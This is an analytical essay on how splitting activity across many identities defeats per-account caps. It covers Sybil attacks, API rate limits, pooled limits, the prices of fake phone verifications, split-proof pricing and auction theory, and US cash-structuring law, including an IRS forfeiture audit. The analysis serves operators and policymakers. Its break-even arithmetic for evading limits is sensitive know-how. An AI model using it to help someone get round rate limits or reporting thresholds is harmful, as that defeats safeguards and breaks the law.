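# Splitting activity across identities to stay under per-entity caps

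## What a cap on each account counts, and how splitting defeats it

Suppose an online service allows each account 100 actions a day, and one customer opens 50 accounts. Each account stays within the limit, but the customer can take 5,000 actions a day.

*Per-identity caps*, which limit how much anyone may do under one identity in a given period, are common. Governments restrict how much one person may give to a political candidate, or how much of certain cold medicines one customer may buy. Exchanges restrict the positions of individual traders, ticket sellers restrict purchases per buyer, and websites and AI companies restrict what one account may do. An *identity* is whatever the cap counts, such as a named customer, an account, a network connection or an *agent instance* (one running copy of an AI agent, with its own task and context). The *controller* is the person, organisation or system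 that decides what one or more identities do. The people who write a cap usually worry about controllers, but they can only count identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* gives online voting as an example of a service that depends on each person having only one identity, since a person with many can vote many times.

*Splitting* means dividing activity among several identities or transactions so that each stays under a limit. It can be done openly. When one controller secretly poses as many separate participants, computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* introduced the term in 2002 for computer networks that have no central register of members. A machine on such a network has no physical knowledge of the others, only the identities they present. The paper also proves that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule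 out the attack under realistic conditions.

Web standards let server operators choose what to count. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined the standard reply to a user who has sent too many requests. Their example limits each logged-in user to 50 requests an hour, but an operator may recognise users by their login credentials or by a cookie, the small record that a browser stores for a site. Anyone can delete a cookie, so a limit that relies on one is easy to escape. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft standard from May 2026 (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), describes a limit by its quota, its time window and its "partition key", which determines whose allowance a request uses up. Operators may assign keys by user, application, resource or a combination of these. A controller who splits activity across identities gains several keys, each with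 its own allowance.

### The break-even arithmetic

Let *c* be the cap, *n* the number of identities a controller has, and *x* the amount the controller wants to do in one period. The controller gets

min(*x*, *nc*).

If each account is capped at 100 actions, a customer with 50 accounts can take up to 5,000 in total, which is enough for one who wants 3,000 but not for one who wants 8,000.

Whether this pays depends on two more quantities. Let each unit of activity be worth *v* to the controller, and let *f* be the *identity cost* per period: what the controller pays, in money, effort or risk, for one more usable identity. Another fully used identity brings in *vc*, so it pays when

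*vc* > *f*.

If the controller has only *r* units left to place, fewer than a full allowance, the last identity is worth adding if *vr* > *f*. Reaching a total of *X* takes *X*/*c* identities, rounded up, and costs about *fX*/*c*.

The market price of phone verification gives a real value for *f*. Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text a code to it, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of a number to receive that code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo-ID rules apply.

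Suppose each action is worth one cent and the service closes each account after a single day. At the American price, an account used up to its cap brings in $1.00 for $0.26, and the 50 accounts of the opening example bring in $50 for $13. At the Japanese price, each account loses $3.93. But if the Japanese account lasts five days, its cost falls to about 99 cents a day and it makes a small profit. How quickly a service finds and closes accounts therefore matters as much as the cost of opening one.

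These prices are better treated as minimums. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, a buyer who paid the average American price for failures too would spend about $1.24 per working account, which is more than a one-day account earns here. The buyer would also need labour and risk prosecution. *The Price of Forgery*, a paper posted to a forum for research on the Ethereum blockchain, proposes rating each method of verifying people by the market price of forging an identity that the method accepts. This would amount to publishing a large part of *f* for each method.

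An obvious response is to lower the cap. The table still uses the American price and a value of one cent per action, and adds an honest user with one account who wants 30 actions a day.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 5,000 actions | Cost of those accounts | Value of one full account | Actions the honest user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $13 | $1.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | $26 | $0.50 | 0 |
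| 20 | 250 | $65 | $0.20 | 10 |
| 10 | 500 | $130 | $0.10 | 20 |

Splitting gets more expensive with each row of the table and becomes unprofitable once the cap drops below *f*/*v*, which is 26. The honest user hits the limit before the cap gets that low. A different controller, for whom each action is worth ten cents, still makes money at a cap of 10. Some honest users will respond to a tight cap by opening a second account, which makes a second account weaker evidence of abuse.

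Raising the identity cost *f* targets splitting better, because an honest user pays it once and a splitter pays it *n* times. At $2 a day per identity, the controller spends $100 to get $50 worth of actions. But that price also turns away everyone who values the service at less than $2 a day.

Some goals, such as winning a vote, are worth nothing until the controller reaches a certain total. Splitting is then worthwhile only if the value of the goal, *V*, exceeds the total cost of the identities, *fX*/*c*. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* (2008) gives a general version of this condition, in which the ratio of the goal's value to the cost of each identity must exceed a critical value for that application. In the simple case here, the critical value is *X*/*c*, the number of identities the goal requires. The paper recommends a recurring fee as a deterrent.

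### Counting accounts together

The operator can also try to reduce *n* through *aggregation*, which means adding up the activity of all identities believed to have the same controller before applying the limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), American banks must treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. Aggregation depends on knowing which identities belong together. If the service in the opening example recognises that 30 of the 50 accounts have the same controller but misses the other 20, the customer still has 21 allowances and 2,100 actions.

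A *pooled limit* removes the need to detect splitting by giving a controller one allowance that all of its identities share. According to *Rate limits*, by the AI company Anthropic, customers can divide their organisation into workspaces, each with its own limit, but the organisation-wide limit applies "even if workspace limits add up to more". OpenAI likewise sets limits for organisations and the projects inside them, not for individual users. The pool matters because projects are easy to create. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, an organisation can create up to 2,000 by default, so a cap of 100 on each project would allow a total of 200,000 if there were no organisation-wide limit. With a pool of size *P*, the controller gets min(*x*, *nc*, *P*), so adding projects can't raise its total above *P*.

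To get past the pool, a controller has to pass for a second organisation, which is harder than creating a second project. Anthropic also starts new organisations, and those with little usage history, on lower limits, partly because of fraud and abuse. This lowers *c* only for fresh identities, which makes splitting more expensive because the splitter needs many of them. Established customers keep their allowance, but honest newcomers also get the lower limits.

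A *system-wide cap* limits total activity in a market, service or resource, whoever causes it. Nottingham and Fielding also allow for this kind of cap, since a server may count requests across the whole machine or a group of machines. Splitting cannot breach such a cap, but it can change who gets the capacity. If the service in the example can handle 10,000 actions a day, the customer with 50 accounts may take half of them, and other people will find the service full.

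### Where extra identities come from

Controllers get extra identities in four ways, and a check that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

People who split their activity can invent identities by registering names that belong to nobody. The market for phone verification codes mostly serves this purpose, and it extends well beyond social media. COTSI's *Methodology*, which describes how the Cambridge index works, lists Amazon Web Services and OpenAI among the platforms the index tracks. Vendors can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, recovering its cost from the popular ones before selling verifications for the rest. The cost of a fake identity on one platform therefore depends partly on demand for fake accounts on others, which the platform's staff cannot control.

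They can buy or steal existing identities. Some of the smaller vendors in the Cambridge study resell existing accounts. These accounts have already passed the sign-up checks and may have years of ordinary use behind them, so a low starting limit for new accounts does not restrict them.

A controller can also use *nominees*, real people who lend or sell the use of their own identities. American campaign finance shows why document checks don't catch them. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits* puts the most an individual may give a candidate in 2025–2026 at $3,500 per election. A rich donor with 50 willing nominees could deliver $175,000, all of it under real people's names. This is illegal because, as Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Contribution Limits Increase* explains, one person may not provide another with the funds to contribute. But the law firm also notes that each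 spouse has a separate limit even if only one of them has an income, so a couple can give a candidate $14,000 from a joint account over a primary and a general election. Which people count as separate is partly a decision for lawmakers. Nominees are usually the hardest source of identities to use, since the controller must find and trust them, and each is a potential witness.

The newest source of extra identities is copying software, since running another agent instance takes computing power but no phone number or accomplice. Anthropic lets one organisation make up to 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar objects, and it also pools this limit across the organisation. If another service gave each instance its own allowance, *n* would be the number of copies the controller chose to run.

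### Splitting over time and among providers

A controller with a single identity can still split activity over time. Someone who does 100 actions today and 100 tomorrow has fully complied with a cap of 100 a day, which is a problem only if whoever set the cap wanted to limit the total. But if allowances reset at midnight, a user can do 100 actions just before midnight and 100 just after. Anthropic refills allowances continuously, which avoids a sudden reset, and Polli and colleagues show how an operator can apply two windows at once, such as 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day.

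Spreading activity among providers needs no false identity either. It works when each provider adds up only its own records, which some rules require. Under such rules, spreading can be legitimate. For example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, covers $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of account ownership. The FDIC's *Your Insured Deposits* states that deposits at separately chartered banks are insured separately, so a person with $1 million can insure all of it by using four banks. Using four branches of one bank would not work, because the FDIC's *General Principles* requires adding those accounts together. Two banks with the same parent company still count as separate banks.

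Investigators often meet all of these at once. *Structuring* is the legal term for arranging cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement. *Appendix G*, published by the FFIEC, the council that coordinates US bank examiners, quotes the American definition, which covers a person acting alone or with others, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. Structuring is an offence because of its purpose. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday may be structuring or may be depositing a shop's takings, and the council tells banks to look at the customer's history rather than assume structuring.

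### Hard caps and reporting thresholds

A customer of an American bank may deposit any amount of cash, but the bank files a report if the deposit exceeds $10,000. That figure is a reporting threshold, whereas a hard cap blocks the activity itself. Campaign contribution limits are hard caps, because a candidate may not keep the excess.

One article of the European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation sets both a cap and a reporting threshold at €10,000. Businesses that sell goods or services may not make or accept a cash payment above that amount, whether in one operation or in several that appear linked. Cash deposits at a bank may exceed it, but those that do must be reported to the national financial intelligence unit. The rules apply from 10 July 2027, according to The Deep Dive's *Europe Moves to Standardize Cash Limits and ID Checks*. Online services can also choose between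 blocking and reviewing activity above a limit. OpenAI advises developers who build on its models to limit each user's activity, and to consider either a hard cap or a manual review for users who exceed the limit.

Under a hard cap, splitting allows more activity, and it is worthwhile when *vc* > *f*. Under a reporting threshold, the controller could carry out the same activity without splitting, and splits only to avoid the report. Splitting is then worthwhile if going unnoticed is worth more than *fX*/*c*. For a shopkeeper with lawful takings, going unnoticed is worth close to nothing beyond avoiding some paperwork, so a pattern of deposits just under the threshold suggests a motive in a way that a second account on a busy website does not. A threshold can also be much lower than a hard cap without hurting honest people, since crossing it only means that someone files a form, although someone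 also has to read the forms.

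## What theory proves about separate identities and splitting

An operator who wants to limit what each controller does can try to stop anyone from having more than one identity, or can accept that some people will have several and choose rules under which extra identities bring no benefit. Computer scientists and economists have proved limits on both approaches.

### Douceur's four lemmas

Douceur models a network whose participants communicate only by broadcasting messages. Honest participants follow the rules and present one identity each, while attackers can do anything their resources allow. The other assumptions help the defenders, since every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and everyone can use public-key cryptography. A participant can use a cryptographic key as an identity that nobody else can forge. This proves that two messages came from the same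 identity, but not that two identities belong to different participants.

Without an authority to consult, a participant can test newcomers directly or accept those vouched for by identities that have already passed. A direct test requires something that one participant could not easily do twice at once. The tester might ask for a reply within a short time, ask each identity to store a large block of random data, or set a puzzle that takes many guesses to solve and one step to check. The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, which limits how demanding the test can be.

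By Lemma 1, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down). This is because if one share of resources is enough to pass a test once, ρ shares are enough to pass it ⌊ρ⌋ times. For example, if an old phone can pass the test, a server with 200 times the phone's power can present 200 identities.

If the tests are not simultaneous, one attacker can present any number of identities (Lemma 2). The attacker passes the test under one identity, then reuses the same processor or connection for the next. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and expel any identity that fails. But honest participants must then also keep most of their storage reserved for the test.

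The other two lemmas deal with vouching. Suppose a newcomer gets in once *q* accepted identities vouch for it. By Lemma 3, a group of attackers can then create unlimited identities if it has at least *q* members. A smaller group of *m* attackers can do the same if its combined resources match those of *q* + *m* of the weakest participants. By Lemma 1, each attacker gets as many identities as its resources cover, and each loses less than one to rounding down. The group therefore has at least *q* identities, which can vouch for any number of others. If newcomers need ten vouchers, three attackers with the combined resources of 13 of the weakest participants are enough.

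Lemma 4 applies even to a single attacker with no more power than the weakest participant. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, the attacker can divide them into groups of *q* and take the test under a different name for each group. Every name ends up with *q* vouchers. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, the attacker gets 100 identities. A system that could survive a third of its identities being false would then fail if one participant in 300 attacked. Requiring 100 vouchers would limit the attacker to ten identities, but an honest newcomer would have to satisfy 100 testers.

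The lemmas allow a defence only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and newcomers need more vouchers than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions. This is a judgement about real networks, not part of the proof, but it is hard to dispute when a phone and a data centre can join the same network.

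### What a certifier has to check

Most services that cap accounts have a central operator, so the lemmas don't apply to them directly. But an operator avoids the result only by checking that each person has just one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for doing this. In practice, according to the survey, somebody has to check manually or in person, which is slow and expensive for a large system. The certifier must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities. A code sent by text message doesn't check uniqueness, since one person can hold many numbers. Credentials issued once per person are an attempt to provide this check.

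Some systems depend on a certifier even though their designers did not plan it. Douceur's example is CFS, a shared storage system that derived identities from internet addresses and so relied on the bodies that allocate them. A privacy feature proposed for a newer version of the Internet Protocol would have removed much of that central allocation, so a change made for reasons unrelated to CFS could have undone its protection.

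Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, get further than Douceur without a central authority by using the fact that machines have locations. Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are a distance *d* apart, and the only attacker is less than *d*/2 from A. The attacker can delay replies to seem farther away but can't seem nearer, so none of its identities can pass as being within *d*/2 of B. Someone who stores a file with ten identities near A and ten near B knows that at least ten different machines hold it, without knowing which ten.

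This method works if message delays reliably track distance. It suits file storage better than enforcing caps, because it gives a minimum number of separate machines but does not identify which accounts belong together. It would also count one controller with machines in two cities as two.

### Attacks that are possible but do not pay

Margolin and Levine, in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, accept that nobody can rule out the attack and work out what it costs. Suppose an attacker runs *n* identities, each costing *f* per round, and needs *R*(*n*) rounds on average to reach a goal worth *V*. The expected cost is *n* × *R*(*n*) × *f*. The attacker will choose the *n* that makes this as small as possible. If γ is the smallest value of *n* × *R*(*n*), the attack is worthwhile on average when

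*V* ≥ γ*f*.

So γ, the critical value mentioned earlier, is the number of fees that an attacker with the best plan should expect to pay.

Their detailed example is onion routing, the method that the Tor network uses to hide who is communicating with whom. Each message passes through several relays, run by different peers. An attacker who controls both the first and the last relay can connect the sender to the recipient. If there are *N* honest peers and each end of the path is a random draw, an attacker with *n* identities controls both ends with probability (*n*/(*N* + *n*))². The expected cost with a recurring fee is then

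*f*(*N* + *n*)²/*n*,

which is smallest when *n* = *N*. This gives γ = 4*N*. With 1,373 peers and a fee of $0.01 a round, the attack breaks even when the goal is worth $54.92.

| Attacker's identities | Average rounds until success | Total cost, one-time fee | Total cost, recurring fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 473,000 | $0.02 | $9,453 |
| 137 | 121 | $1.37 | $166.43 |
| 1,373 | 4 | $13.73 | $54.92 |
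| 2,746 | 2.25 | $27.46 | $61.79 |

A one-time fee barely deters a patient attacker, who can buy two identities for two cents and wait. A recurring fee makes waiting expensive. It also makes larger networks safer, because the attacker's minimum cost grows in proportion to the number of honest peers. Under a one-time fee, according to the survey, that cost stays constant regardless of network size.

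Still, $54.92 is a low price for learning whom a particular person is writing to. Deterring an attacker who valued that information at $10,000 would take a fee of about $1.82 per peer per round, which honest peers, many of them volunteers, would also have to pay. The calculation also assumes that attackers pay the same fee as everyone else, which is doubtful if they can hijack other people's machines.

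### Charges that give no reason to split

Instead of making identities expensive, an operator can look for a charge under which the number of identities makes no difference. Let *T*(*x*) be the charge to one identity for *x* units of use. Someone who splits *x* + *y* units between two identities pays *T*(*x*) + *T*(*y*) instead of *T*(*x* + *y*). Splitting never saves money if

*T*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *T*(*x*) + *T*(*y*).

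The opposite manoeuvre is merging, in which two customers share one identity. Merging never saves money if the inequality points the other way. A charge that is immune to both must therefore satisfy

*T*(*x* + *y*) = *T*(*x*) + *T*(*y*)

for all amounts *x* and *y*. Mathematicians call this Cauchy's functional equation.

Applying the equation repeatedly gives *T*(*kx*) = *kT*(*x*) for any whole number *k*. One unit is *m* pieces of size 1/*m*, so each piece costs *T*(1)/*m*, and *k* of them cost (*k*/*m*)*T*(1). So any fraction *x* costs *px*, where *p* = *T*(1) is the price of one unit. This completes the proof for a service that counts whole actions.

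For quantities that can take any value, such as running time, the proof needs one more condition, because the equation also has solutions that vary without limit between the fractions. It is enough that the charge is never negative. More use then can't cost less, since *T*(*x* + *y*) equals *T*(*x*) plus *T*(*y*), and *T*(*y*) is at least zero. Any amount *x* lies between two fractions that can be arbitrarily close together, so *T*(*x*) lies between *p* times the lower fraction and *p* times the higher one. Both bounds can be made arbitrarily close to *px*, so *T*(*x*) = *px* and the charge is proportional to use.

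| Charge to each identity | 100 units under one identity | 50 units under each of two | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent a unit | $1.00 | $1.00 | neither |
| 20 cents, plus 1 cent a unit | $1.20 | $1.40 | merging |
| 1 cent a unit up to 50, then half a cent | $0.75 | $1.00 | merging |
| 1 cent a unit up to 50, then 2 cents | $1.50 | $1.00 | splitting |
| Free, with a cap of 50 | not allowed | free | splitting |

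A per-identity cap is an extreme version of the rising price in the fourth row, with a price of zero up to the limit and an infinite price after it. People have a reason to split their use across identities whenever the average price per unit rises with use.

In practice the requirement is looser. An operator who doesn't mind customers sharing an account needs only the first inequality, which also permits entry fees and volume discounts. Because a second identity costs something, the operator can also add a small surcharge on heavy use without making splitting profitable. At 26 cents per identity, splitting loses money if it avoids a 20-cent surcharge but is still profitable if it avoids the 50-cent surcharge in the table.

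### Dividing a fixed amount

The same logic applies when people divide something limited. Suppose a bankrupt firm has $90 left and owes one creditor $100 and another $50. Equal shares would give each creditor $45. But if the larger creditor splits the claim between two names, each of the three names receives $30, and that creditor collects $60. Dividing the money in proportion to the claims gives the larger creditor $60 and the smaller one $30, however many names they use.

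*Coalitional Manipulations and Generalized Proportional Rules* (Ju and Miyagawa, 2003) proved that only rules of this proportional type resist both splitting and merging. The proof needs at least three claimants and also arrives at Cauchy's equation. It assumes that payments are bounded above or below, which rules out the equation's nonlinear solutions. The rate may depend on the total of all claims, because splitting does not change it.

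It is easier to design a rule that only has to resist splitting. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies how a cryptocurrency should divide a reward among miners, who contribute the computing power that runs it. Suppose two miners have equal power. If shares are proportional to the square root of each identity's power, a miner who splits into two equal identities raises their combined share from 50% to about 59%. If shares are proportional to the square of each identity's power, the same split cuts the miner's share to about 33%, but miners can then gain by merging.

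Chen and colleagues proved that the proportional rule, which Bitcoin uses, is the only one that treats miners alike, pays out the whole reward without charging anyone, and resists both splitting and a weak form of merging. The proof assumes that miners care only about their average reward. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single winner, chosen with probability proportional to computing power, so a small miner could wait years for a first payment. If miners dislike this risk, no rule that pays anything can treat them alike, stay within budget and resist both manoeuvres. This helps explain why miners form pools. Giving every miner an exact fraction of each reward would solve the problem.

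### Queues

Queues have a similar problem. Suppose a computer runs the shortest job first, and Ana has a four-hour job and Ben a three-hour job. Ben's job runs first, so Ana's finishes after seven hours. If Ana splits hers into two two-hour jobs under different names, both run before Ben's and she is done after four hours. Running the longest job first would instead encourage users to combine jobs.

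In *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, Moulin (2008) proved that every rule without a random element is vulnerable to splitting, merging or both. He proposed a rule that randomly picks the job to be served last, with probability proportional to length, then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. Ana's job has a 4/7 chance of being last. If Ana splits it in half, the chance that one of the halves is last is still 4/7, and the expected wait is about 5.7 hours either way. Total delay under this rule is at most twice the minimum possible.

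Splitting can still hurt other people. In this example it raises Ben's expected wait from about 4.7 to 5.4 hours, even though Ana gains nothing. The result assumes that users care only about their average wait, so someone with a deadline might have a reason to split.

*On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that when a server runs the shortest jobs first and sees how long a job is but not whose it is, no system of payments between users can prevent both merging and splitting. These results are for a single server. Banerjee and Trudeau (2026), in *Queueing and Scheduling Problems with Multiple Servers*, found that several standard properties of single-server scheduling fail with more servers unless jobs can be divided into arbitrarily small pieces. They did not study splitting under false names, but their findings are a reason not to assume that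 Moulin's guarantee holds in a data centre.

### Auctions and votes

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies auctions in which people can bid on combinations of items. In the standard design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, each winner pays the value that other bidders lose because the winner took part. This means nobody can gain by misstating what the items are worth to them, as long as each bidder uses one name.

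Suppose one bidder values each of two items at $7, and a rival will pay $12 for the pair but nothing for a single item. Under one name, the first bidder wins both items and pays $12. If the bidder uses two names and bids $7 on a different item under each, each name pays $5 for the value its presence takes from the others. That is the $12 the rival would get without the name, minus the $7 the other name gets with it. The bidder therefore pays $10 in total for the same two items.

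Yokoo and colleagues call an auction *false-name-proof* if bidders always do best to bid honestly under a single name. They proved that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and also always give the items to the people who value them most. The same numbers show why:

- If two separate people each want one item at $7, they should win against the $12 rival. Each would still win with any bid above $5, so an honest auction can't charge either of them more than about $5.
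- A single bidder who wants both items at $7 each could pose as those two people. The auction therefore can't charge that bidder more than about $10 for the pair.
- Someone who values the items at $5.50 each, or $11 together, should lose to the rival. But by claiming to value them at $7 each, this person wins the pair for about $10, so honest bidding is no longer best.

The problem arises because the rival wants the items only as a pair. The standard auction avoids this problem when items are substitutes, such as identical units where each additional one is worth less to the buyer.

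A seller who cares about efficiency may do better to tolerate some false names than to prevent them. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes the simplest false-name-proof auction, which sells everything as one lot to the highest bidder. This is wasteful if different people want different items. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) finds that the standard auction still achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best possible result despite false names, provided there is a limit on how much more items are worth together than apart.

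Voting is even harder to protect against false identities. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that if identities are free to create, the best false-name-proof rule for two options is to adopt one only when every voter chooses it, and otherwise to flip a coin. Under this rule, if 100 voters choose one option and a single voter chooses the other, each option has an even chance of winning.

They also describe two ways to do better. The first is to let each extra vote raise an option's chance of winning by only one percentage point, so that a second identity is worth at most 1% of what the voter stands to gain. Someone who would pay $20 to win would then lose money by buying a second identity for more than 20 cents. But an option that leads by 25 votes will still lose a quarter of the time. The second is to hold an ordinary majority vote and check only some of the winning side. If the result is 60 to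 40, the organiser asks 41 of the 60 to prove that they are different people. If they all do, the winning side has more real voters than the losing side could have. Otherwise the organiser removes those who fail to respond and starts again.

### What a proportional charge cannot do

Charging in proportion to use removes the reason to split, but it does not guarantee a limit on total use. If an action costs one cent and is worth ten cents to a controller, the controller will buy as many as possible, under one identity or fifty. Total use depends on demand, which the operator has to guess. The operator can raise the price for everyone as total use grows, which creates no reason to split, or add a system-wide cap. Either will hold the total down, but the people willing to pay most will get most of the capacity.

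Proportional charges defeat the purpose of many caps. Limits on campaign contributions exist to stop rich donors from buying as much influence as they can afford, and a fixed price per dollar contributed would let them do that. Proportional charges also fall short when harm grows faster than use, for example if 5,000 actions by one controller do more than 50 times the damage of 100. In these cases the operator wants to restrict heavy users more than in proportion to their use. By the derivation above, any charge per identity that does this rewards splitting, unless extra identities cost enough or the operator can tell which ones belong together.

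## Cash deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold

Someone who splits a cash deposit to stay below the $10,000 US reporting threshold gains only secrecy. In response, the government requires banks to add transactions together and treats this splitting as a crime.

### How the rule developed

The $10,000 threshold is older than the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which now governs it. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, a 1945 Treasury regulation already required financial institutions to report cash transactions at that level unless they judged them legitimate and customary. The Act called for reports that would be highly useful to investigators but left the amount to the Treasury, which chose $10,000 in 1972. Officials at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that now administers the Act, could not give GAO any record of why the Treasury chose that amount.

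The law required banks, not their customers, to report large cash deposits, and courts disagreed about whether a customer who kept each deposit small had broken any law. Congress settled the question in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made such structuring an offence. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to aggregate related transactions. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect a crime, including structuring. A customer who keeps deposits below $10,000 to avoid a report may therefore lead the bank to file a suspicious activity report.

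The 1986 offence applied only to people who acted "willfully", and the Supreme Court ruled on what that meant in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of it. After the casino's staff explained the reporting rule, he went around the local banks, buying a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew banks had to report large cash transactions.

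Congress removed the wilfulness requirement later that year. According to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), prosecutors now have to prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. The person is then guilty even if they didn't know structuring was a crime.

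### How a bank adds up one day's cash

To check cash deposits against the $10,000 threshold, a bank starts with all the cash transactions at its domestic branches on one business day. Under the current rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. Cash that a shop deposits on Saturday and Sunday can therefore all count towards Monday's total.

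The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has not crossed the threshold.

Next, the bank groups the transactions in two ways, because the rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" a person. One total is for whoever hands over the cash, and the other is for whoever benefits from it. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who pays $5,000 into a personal account and later that day pays $6,000 into an employer's account. Suppose a colleague also pays $4,500 into the employer's account. The bank then has these totals to consider:

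| Whose total | Deposits counted | Total | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee, as depositor | $5,000 + $6,000 | $11,000 | yes |
| The employer, as account holder | $6,000 + $4,500 | $10,500 | yes |
| The colleague, as depositor | $4,500 | $4,500 | no |

FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, so common ownership alone is no reason to add their deposits together. A bank can depart from this presumption if it knows that the businesses are not independent, for example because they share staff and an address, or because one repeatedly pays the other's bills. The bank must then report deposits of $6,000 by one company and $5,000 by the other as a total of $11,000.

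The rule depends on what the bank knows, but it doesn't specify how much the bank must do to find out. GAO found that some banks record who makes each cash deposit, whatever its size. One large bank starts at $500, and three others don't record this below $10,000. Each bank thought it was following the rule. A bank that doesn't record who makes small deposits can still total them by account, but it will often miss when one person pays into several accounts.

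The rule also applies to each institution separately. If a customer deposits $9,000 at one bank and $9,000 at another, neither bank has anything to report under the rule, and neither can see the other's records. The rule also doesn't carry totals over from one day to the next. But the structuring offence covers splitting across banks and across days, as FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) confirms.

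Investigators can sometimes make connections that the banks cannot. FinCEN keeps the reports from all institutions in one database, and most of the agencies GAO interviewed search every type of report at once. If two banks each file a suspicious activity report on the same customer, one search can find both. This only works if at least one of the banks noticed something suspicious.

### Why the offence covers lawful money

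Making an extra cash deposit takes little more than another visit to a bank. Where a bank can't add deposits together, the main deterrent is punishment. Structuring carries up to five years in prison, with a higher maximum for people who combine it with other crimes or structure more than $100,000 in a year. The government may also seize and keep all the money involved (forfeiture).

One argument for applying the structuring offence to lawful money is practical. Reports are meant to point investigators towards crimes they don't yet know about. If investigators had to prove where the money came from before acting on structuring, the offence would be least useful when the evasion had worked. Lawfully earned cash can also be part of a crime, as when a shop owner hides takings from the tax authorities or withdraws money before a fraudulent bankruptcy.

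Police also value the threshold because it leads people to split deposits to stay below it, which may produce a suspicious activity report. In GAO's survey of the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, an estimated 51% called this effect very important and another 37% called it somewhat important. Criminals who stay below the threshold have to make more deposits, which gives bank staff more chances to notice them.

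Some people avoid reports for reasons unrelated to crime. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers, uneasy about giving personal details, cancel a large transaction or break it up. A customer who first learns of the reporting rule from a teller and immediately breaks up the transaction may have committed a federal crime. TIGTA argues that Congress did not create the reports just so the government could enforce the reporting requirement. On this view, structuring is worth pursuing when it leads to evidence of another crime.

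### The 2017 audit of IRS seizures

TIGTA tested whether it led to something else. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had been seizing money from bank accounts based on deposit patterns. It used civil forfeiture, which lets the government keep property without convicting its owner of a crime. The auditors drew a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations that led to such seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, then dropped five that did not belong in the audit.

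The auditors could not determine the source of the money in 23 of the remaining 301 cases. Of the other 278, only 26 involved an illegal source or another illegal activity. The auditors found no evidence of either in the other 252 (91%), although the IRS established tax violations in 21 of them. Structuring was the only apparent offence in the remaining 231 cases, from which the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

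Even if all 23 undetermined cases had involved other crimes, the share without evidence of them would still have been 84%. The 91% figure covers only cases in which the IRS chose to seize money, so it may not hold for everyone who structures deposits. It may also include people who committed other crimes, because some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures soon after someone spotted a pattern. Investigators who stop at the pattern will find few other crimes, whether or not there are any.

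The auditors obtained records of 229 interviews with owners. In most of them (141), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose. In 39, the owner said they wanted to keep the transactions from the government. Many of these people had probably committed the offence as Congress wrote it.

Other owners gave explanations that agents could have checked. In 54 interviews, the owner gave a reason that the auditors considered realistic, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could carry. In 43 of those, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered it. Another 30 owners gave reasons such as advice from a friend or bank employee, a wish to avoid the paperwork, or fear of carrying more cash. Agents held 210 of the 229 interviews after the seizure, so the judge who approved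 the seizure usually had not heard from the owner.

The deposit records were also ambiguous. The auditors had usable seizure documents for 235 investigations. In 87 of them, the bank had already added up same-day transactions and filed the report that the customer was supposedly evading. In 68, the customer had also made some transactions above $10,000. Both patterns could reflect a clumsy attempt to avoid reports or no attempt at all.

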